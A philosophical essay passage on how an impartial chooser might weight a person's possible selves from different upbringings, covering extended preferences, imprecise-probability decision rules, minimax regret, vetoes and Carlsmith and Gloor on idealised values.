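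Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, gives a reason to leave beliefs out. Jocelyn and Kit are deciding who will wash up. Jocelyn thinks it will probably rain, and Kit thinks it probably won't. They both like the plan on which Kit washes up if it rains and Jocelyn does if it stays dry, but only because each expects the other to have to do it. It would be strange to count their agreement in the plan's favour. The same reasoning supports keeping beliefs out of Mara's table.

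Bradley mainly asks how an impartial judge should deal with *ambiguity*, which arises when she lacks the evidence to give precise probabilities to states of the world. He starts from three conditions that seem very weak. The judge must not care who gets which level of well-being. If one policy is at least as good as another however the world turns out, she must judge it at least as good overall. And if two policies involve the same amount of inequality in every state, she must prefer one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

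These conditions already imply that a given risk is equally good for everyone. For any uncertain prospect, some certain level of well-being would be just as good for Jocelyn. Suppose one policy gives Jocelyn the prospect and Kit the certain level, and another swaps them. In every state, the policies differ only in who gets what, so they are equally good overall. They are also equally good for Jocelyn, so if one were better for Kit, it would be better overall. The certain level must therefore be just as good as the prospect for Kit too.

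Bradley also shows that the same conditions rule out caution about ambiguity. This doesn't refute the ignorant observer, because she is cautious about who she will be, not about the state of the world. But it shows that seemingly modest requirements of impartiality can forbid a kind of caution that many people find reasonable. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to respect the differences between the Maras. If the village Mara would worry about every harvest and the aid workers' Mara would enjoy the uncertainty, an impartial judge who accepted Bradley's conditions would still have to treat the same spread of well-being as equally good for both.

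### By whose standard?

Whichever rule the observer follows, she has to compare one person's life with another's. For example, she has to judge whether it is better to be the village Mara with her own farm or the city Mara at a foreign university. Such preferences between combinations of a person's circumstances and characteristics, including her tastes, are called *extended preferences*.

Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if they knew enough. People's preferences differ because their biology, education and experience differ. He argued that if we describe each life fully enough to include all these causes, we can find a single function that fits everyone.

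Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, finds a mistake in this argument. Suppose that how much a woman values comfort ($c$) compared with excitement ($e$) depends on her age ($t$), and that this function represents her preferences:

$$U(c, e;\, t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \Big(1 - \frac{t}{100}\Big)\log e.$$

If she has more comfort than excitement, $U$ rises as she gets older, but that doesn't mean she likes ageing. Dividing $U$ by $t/100$ gives $\log c + (100/t - 1)\log e$, which represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at each age but falls with age if $e$ is greater than 1. Her age explains her preferences, but neither function measures how much she likes being that age.

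We could make the same mistake with Mara's table. The farm is worth 1 to the village Mara and 0 to the city Mara, but this doesn't show that anyone would rather have grown up in the village. Each upbringing causes the wants in its row, and none of those wants are about upbringings. If we asked the Maras to compare their whole lives, they might well disagree. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite.

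Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, also reject Harsanyi's claim that everyone would agree. They don't find extended preferences mysterious, since someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even though she will never get to choose. But they argue that basing comparisons of well-being on such preferences has one of three unattractive results: the theory overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a huge number of lives incomparable, or makes the link between preferences and well-being oddly indirect and ungrounded.

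If the Maras disagree about whose life is better, we could combine their rankings. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads to a problem like the one in Arrow's impossibility theorem. They recommend giving up the condition that the order of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Mara's case has a more basic difficulty, because we wanted a common scale so that we could average her selves' wants. If we get that scale by averaging their extended preferences, we first have to decide how much each self's opinion about it should count.

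Harsanyi wanted the observer to make these comparisons by imagining herself in each person's place. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that a person may have attributes the observer couldn't acquire without ceasing to be herself. This should be less of a problem for Mara, because on Kripke's view she could have grown up in the city and still been Mara. But Sobel's doubt remains about whether someone who knows several lives can experience each one the way a person who knows only that life would.

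Adler also points out that people may prefer a life for the wrong kind of reason. The village Mara might say she would rather be the aid workers' Mara because she admires her, while thinking that such a life is morally better but worse for the person living it. Adler would base comparisons on sympathy instead of empathy, so that the judge cares about the people whose lives she compares but doesn't have to imagine being them. He expects sympathetic judges to differ, and draws on many of them instead of one. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) compares only some pairs of states, and means the comparisons to apply to changes in one person's psychology as well as to different people. Partial comparisons seem a reasonable aim for Mara's case. We may be confident that losing the farm would hurt the village Mara more than missing a year abroad would hurt a mildly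 curious city Mara, but have no idea how to compare the losses of two Maras who both care passionately.

### Fellow citizens and possible selves

The three Maras differ from a small society in how we count them. Once we have decided whose interests a policy should serve, we can list those people, and describing a farmer in more detail doesn't turn her into eight farmers. An equal chance of being each person therefore has a clear meaning for Harsanyi's observer, and the paradoxes of equal probability hardly arise. Upbringings have no such fixed list. If we count three upbringings, equal chances give the village Mara a third, but if we divide the village upbringing into eight more specific ones, she gets eight tenths.

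The members of a society also have claims, because each will have to live under the policy and can object if it ignores her. This is a good reason to count people equally, even if nobody thinks of them as possibilities in a lottery. It is also the best reason for special concern about the worst-off, who could object to a policy that raised the average by making them worse off. The city Mara does not exist, so she is not harmed and has no complaint if the actual Mara buys the farm. We therefore cannot justify either equal weights or maximin by what we owe her.

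Rawls's main complaint against utilitarianism was that he thought it treated a society like a single person, by letting gains to some make up for losses to others. A similar complaint seems to apply to Mara, even though the three Maras are a single person on Kripke's view. We usually accept trade-offs within one life because the person who makes a sacrifice benefits later, as when a woman saves for her old age. If the village Mara gives up the farm because two other Maras wouldn't have wanted it, she doesn't benefit later in her life.

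Harsanyi was free to set his observer's chances because no real lottery ever assigned the observer a place in society. But real events settled whether Mara grew up in the village, and some childhoods were likelier than others. Harsanyi and Rawls both thought that people should use probabilities when there is a basis for them. Someone waiting to find out which Mara she would be should therefore weight each childhood by its likelihood, and so should Mara's grandmother when she writes her will. On this reading, Harsanyi's approach supports realistic rather than equal weights for upbringings.

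We can also think of the reference class problem as the question of how much the veil should hide. Holding a fact fixed, such as who Mara's parents are, amounts to telling the observer that fact before she chooses. In a theory of justice, we have a reason to hide facts that people could use to favour themselves. The observer in Mara's case isn't competing with anyone, so we can't use that reason to decide how much to hide from her.

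Harsanyi's mathematics applies equally well to people who never exist. If a rational observer chooses for Mara, adopts each Mara's tastes when she imagines being her, and treats the two kinds of luck alike, she has to use a weighted average. She also has to place the three Maras' wants on one scale, whether or not the Maras have claims.

Here too, an observer's caution is separate from her probabilities. Suppose two people agree that the chances of the three childhoods were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. One uses the plain average and buys the farm. The other gives weight $\theta$ to the lowest utility and the rest to that average, as the ignorant observer does with equal chances, and gives the money away if $\theta$ is more than about 0.23. More evidence about Mara's childhood wouldn't settle their disagreement. The cautious one would have to explain whom her caution protects, since the only Mara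 who will live with the decision wants the farm.

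## Can one act without settling on one set of weights?

Mara may have followed every argument about equal, realistic and idealised weights and still not know which to use. She may not need to know, because she could average over her uncertainty about the weights as well, or look for an option that does well whichever weights are right.

### Weights over weights

Suppose Mara is equally confident in three sets of weights: the equal ones, the realistic ones (0.80, 0.15 and 0.05) and the idealised ones (0.1, 0.8 and 0.1). She could score each option under each set and then average the scores by her confidence. If $\mu(w)$ is her confidence in the weights $w$, the result is

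$$\sum_w \mu(w) \sum_h w(h)\,u_h(x) = \sum_h \Big[\sum_w \mu(w)\,w(h)\Big]\,u_h(x).$$

The numbers in square brackets, one for each upbringing, add up to 1, so they are also a set of weights. Here they are about 0.41 for the village, 0.43 for the city and 0.16 for the aid workers, and Mara gives the money away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contains the same calculation for someone who assigns probabilities to probabilities.

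Mara still has to decide how confident to be in each set of weights. If she assigns 80% confidence to the realistic weights and 10% to each of the others, the village's share comes to 0.68 and she buys the farm. She may be unsure about those percentages too, but assigning probabilities to them only adds another level of averaging.

Averaging can also put first an option that doesn't come first under any of the candidate weights. If Mara is torn equally between the realistic weights, under which the farm comes first, and the idealised ones, under which studying abroad does, giving the money away scores highest, at 0.63. Choosing it may be sensible, since it comes second under both. But if she is sure that one of the two sets is correct, she knows that giving the money away isn't the best option under the correct weights.

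Her confidence makes no difference if every candidate puts the same option first, because then every average of them does too.

### Acting only where the weights agree

When someone can't settle on a single probability for an event, the literature on *imprecise probabilities* represents their beliefs with many probability functions at once. The encyclopedia entry compares these functions to a committee whose members each have definite opinions. In Mara's case, each member would hold one set of weights. A set of weights is *admissible* if she isn't prepared to rule it out. The admissible sets form a region within the triangle of all possible weights.

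Mara could then prefer one option to another only if it scores higher under every admissible set of weights, and allow herself any option that no other option beats in this way. Decision theorists call this rule *maximality*. A forum discussion, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, tentatively traces it to a 1970 work by Amartya Sen.

If every set of weights is admissible, Mara can prefer one option to another only when all her selves do. They would all rather give the money away than burn it, but she can't rank the farm, giving the money away and studying abroad against each other.

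To get further, she has to shrink the region. Suppose she thinks each upbringing deserves a weight of at least 0.2. The region is then a smaller triangle, and we need to check only its corners because scores are linear in the weights.

| Weights at the corner (village, city, aid workers) | Farm (F) | Give away (D) | Study abroad (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
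| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Giving beats the farm at every corner, so Mara can rule out the farm. Studying abroad remains an option only because it ties with giving at the second corner. She can therefore give the money away without deciding whether the village should get a weight of 0.2 or 0.6.

This is progress, but it depends on the minimum she chose. The minimum rules out the farm only if it is above one sixth, and studying abroad only if it is above 0.2. A minimum of 0.15 therefore leaves all three options open, while 0.25 leaves only giving. It is hard to think of a fact about Mara's life that would favour one of these minimums over the other.

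The result also depends on how we list the upbringings. If we split the village upbringing into eight kinds and give each of the ten upbringings at least 0.09, those eight together get at least 0.72 and only the farm is left.

If Mara is unsure about the minimum, she might consider several regions and prefer an option only when all of them agree. This has the same effect as merging the regions. If she hesitates between minimums of 0.15 and 0.25, she ends up with 0.15, and all three options are open again.

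The philosopher Jon Williamson uses a similar regress to argue that we should stop at a single probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we should make a model only as complicated as its purpose requires. For example, we include the moon in a model of the tides but leave out Venus. That works well for tides because we can compare the model with the sea, but Mara has nothing to compare her region with.

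Nor should she make the region as large as possible to be safe. Mara's grandmother, writing her will before the birth, might start by allowing every probability from 0 to 1 that the child will grow up in the city. Then she hears that the parents have rented a flat there, which is four times as likely if the child will grow up in the city as if she won't. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, and those in between still fill the whole range, so the range is the same as before and the grandmother has learned nothing. If she had started with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, it would now run from 0.31 to 0.97.

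### The price of leaving options unranked

When Mara can't rank the farm and studying abroad, they aren't equally good, so she can't justify tossing a coin by saying that they are. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Suppose the university adds a small grant, which every Mara would like. Studying abroad with the grant is better than without it, but under maximality with every set of weights admissible, neither version ranks above or below the farm.

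This can leave her worse off when she makes several choices in a row. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of two bets on a coin we know nothing about. The first bet loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. The average value of each bet could be anything from −10 to 15, depending on the coin, so maximality allows us to refuse each of them. But anyone who refuses both misses the certain gain of 5 from taking both.

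The same could happen to Mara. Suppose that one offer would leave the village Mara worse off by 10 and the city Mara better off by 15, that a second would leave the city Mara worse off by 10 and the village Mara better off by 15, and that the aid workers' Mara would like both. Mara may refuse each offer when it comes, even though all her selves would prefer that she accept both.

Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he withdrew this claim after other philosophers pointed out a rule that does. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think a rule can legitimately allow both refusals, and point out that the stricter rule has counterintuitive results elsewhere. The danger seems manageable for Mara as long as she knows that both offers are coming and considers them together.

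Maximality can also be too permissive. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules using a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails. Maximality permits the first option because neither of the others beats it for every chance of heads in that range. But choosing the second option with probability 80% and the third with probability 20% is worth 2.40 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails.

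The weekend cottage is in the same position. With every set of weights admissible, maximality permits it, although it can never come first.

Troffaes's comparison includes a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it ranks first under at least one admissible probability. This excludes both the safe 2.35 and the cottage. By contrast, someone who maximises the worst average payoff, as the most cautious ignorant observer does, would select the 2.35. Troffaes sees advantages in E-admissibility but concludes that the choice of rule depends partly on what the decision-maker wants from it.

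E-admissibility can be too strict if the region has gaps. Suppose only the realistic and the idealised weights are admissible, and no mixture of them is. Giving the money away comes second under both, so E-admissibility rules it out, although it looks like the obvious compromise. Troffaes avoids this by requiring the region to include every mixture of its members.

### Choosing the smallest regret

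Mara may want a rule that picks one option instead of leaving several open. One candidate is *minimax regret*. The regret of an option under given weights is how far it falls short of the best option under those weights:

$$r_w(x) = \max_y U_w(y) - U_w(x).$$

She finds each option's largest regret across the admissible weights and chooses the option with the smallest one. If every set of weights is admissible, the largest regret is 1 for the farm, 0.4 for giving the money away and 1 for studying abroad, so she gives the money away.

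But the choice under this rule also depends on which weights the region includes. Suppose Mara admits only realistic weights, and is unsure whether to hold her parents fixed (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) or only her district (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). In the first case, giving the money away falls 0.18 short of buying the farm. In the second, the farm falls 0.14 short of giving. Studying abroad has a regret of up to 0.63. She therefore buys the farm. If she also admits equal weights, the farm's largest regret rises to 0.40 and she gives the money away instead.

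Minimax regret has a stranger fault, since an option Mara turns down can change her choice among the others. In the earlier case, where she is unsure whether to hold her parents or her district fixed, a charity might also invite her to spend a year volunteering abroad. The village Mara values this at 0.45 and the other two at 0.95. Volunteering scores 0.70 when only the district is fixed, which raises the farm's largest regret to 0.20. The largest regret is still 0.18 for giving the money away, and it is 0.25 for volunteering. So Mara declines the invitation and gives the money away, though she would have spent it on the farm if she had not been invited.

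This would be odd advice from a friend. It makes some sense if Mara wants to limit how badly any one committee member could reproach her, because the invitation gives one of them a new complaint. But the complaint is about an option she won't take.

### A right to say no

Yudkowsky considers what an AI should do when it can't tell what people would end up wanting. One source of this uncertainty is *spread*, the variation between different runs of the extrapolation. For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from *muddle*, where her wishes contradict each other and she would complain with or without the banana, and from *distance*, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her present self.

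He proposed that all three should weaken a wish to make something happen more than a wish to prevent something. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If there is too much spread and muddle, it should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He doubts that this would justify encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

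Part of this follows from ordinary averaging, because protecting cheesecakes does little harm to people today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either policy has a benefit of 100 if the future selves do care about cheesecake, that protecting cheesecakes does 1 unit of harm to people today, and that filling their lives with cheesecakes does 50. If the probability that the future selves care is 80%, each policy has an expected benefit of 80. Protection is clearly worthwhile, and would be even if the probability were only 2%. But 80 is also more than 50, so averaging recommends a life full of cheesecake too. To avoid that, Yudkowsky has to discount positive wishes more heavily. If distance halves their force, the expected benefit of filling lives with cheesecake falls to 40, which is less than the harm.

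Mara could use vetoes instead of choosing weights. If each possible Mara vetoes any option she values at 0, the village Mara vetoes studying abroad and the other two veto the farm. That leaves only giving the money away, however finely we divide the village upbringing.

This works until we include the Mara whose parents lost their savings to a fraudulent charity. She vetoes giving, which leaves no options. To ignore her, we have to say that her upbringing has too little weight to count, just as Yudkowsky's example relies on the figure of 80%. We could require a veto to have a minimum share of the weight behind it. Under the realistic weights, the city Mara and the aid workers' Mara have 20% between them, so they could block the farm if the minimum were 10% but not if it were 25%.

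So a workable veto needs weights, but rough ones are often enough. People who disagree about whether the fraud had a probability of one in a million or one in fifty can still agree to ignore the veto of that version of Mara. With an average, they might have to settle much smaller differences, since moving 0.13 of the weight was enough to eliminate the farm's lead.

Vetoes also depend on what happens by default. Suppose a developer will bulldoze the farm unless Mara buys it. The village Mara can then object to its destruction, much as the future selves object to destroying cheesecakes, but Mara can respect that objection only by taking the positive step the village Mara wants, which is buying the farm.

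In other cases Mara could wait. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future course is unpredictable, so that people could decide for themselves later. If Mara's wants might still develop in different ways, she could rent out the land for a year and see. But she won't learn which childhood to favour by waiting, because she will never have any of the others.

Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky demoted his rules to possible features of a later system, because he worried that an AI which always required compromise would make it too hard for people to replace its original programming with something better. Mara might similarly worry that if every departure from her present life needs the consent of many selves, she may never leave the village.

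### When most selves agree

Carlsmith is more relaxed about disagreement. He grants that different ways of idealising a person may never converge on one set of values, but he expects patterns among the results. Few of his possible selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could. He thinks torturing cats would be a mistake for him because no remotely plausible version of him would want to. He compares this to people who can't agree on a voting procedure but all reject the one under which everybody loses horribly. Many useful concepts are also vague. For example, some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald.

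This is a good reason not to despair, but it matters whether all the selves agree or only most of them. We need weights to say that most agree, because "most" depends on how much each self counts. Most of Mara's selves prefer giving to the farm on both the list of three upbringings and the list of ten. If all her selves reject burning the money, no choice of weights can change that.

We still have to decide which of Mara's possible selves count. A single strange upbringing that made her love burning money would end the unanimity, and excluding that self as implausible means deciding again which upbringings are admissible. Fortunately, people with very different views about upbringings will often exclude that self, though they will then have agreed only that Mara shouldn't burn her money.

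Someone might hope that more reflection would bring the selves closer together, and argue that she has nothing to lose by acting on this hope. She gains by following the selves if they converge, and if they don't, all the outcomes have equal standing, so it doesn't matter that she followed one of them. In a reply to Carlsmith that doesn't attribute this argument to him, Gloor says he thinks it works only for people whose values are still unsettled. A person with firm convictions might give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result.

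We can put this in terms of a bet. Let $p$ be the probability that the selves would converge, $G$ what Mara gains by following them if they do, and $L$ what she loses by giving up her own convictions if they don't. Following them is worthwhile if

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

The argument for following them assumes that $L$ is zero, so any chance of convergence is enough. But suppose the village Mara is sure that she wants the farm, and that the harm of losing it for nothing would equal the benefit of finding the answer her selves agree on. Then the chance of convergence has to be more than a half.

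Gloor develops the point in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He calls a person's values *under-defined* if nothing about her determines a unique set, for instance because small changes in how she reflects would leave her confident of very different things. Some people with under-defined values will find the choice between the results arbitrary, and they lose little by reflecting further. Others will already be committed to one result. Gloor compares them to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters can equally claim to be fit, and who trains for marathons anyway.

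Carlsmith agreed that greater confidence seems to favour a more conservative kind of reflection. In Mara's case, however, that approach would in effect give her actual self more weight the more convinced she is, and the Mara from the sect may be the most convinced of all. Gloor partly answers this by recommending open-minded reflection to people who have an incomplete grasp of their options. That surely includes someone raised in a sect, and it may also include a village Mara who has never met anyone who went to university.
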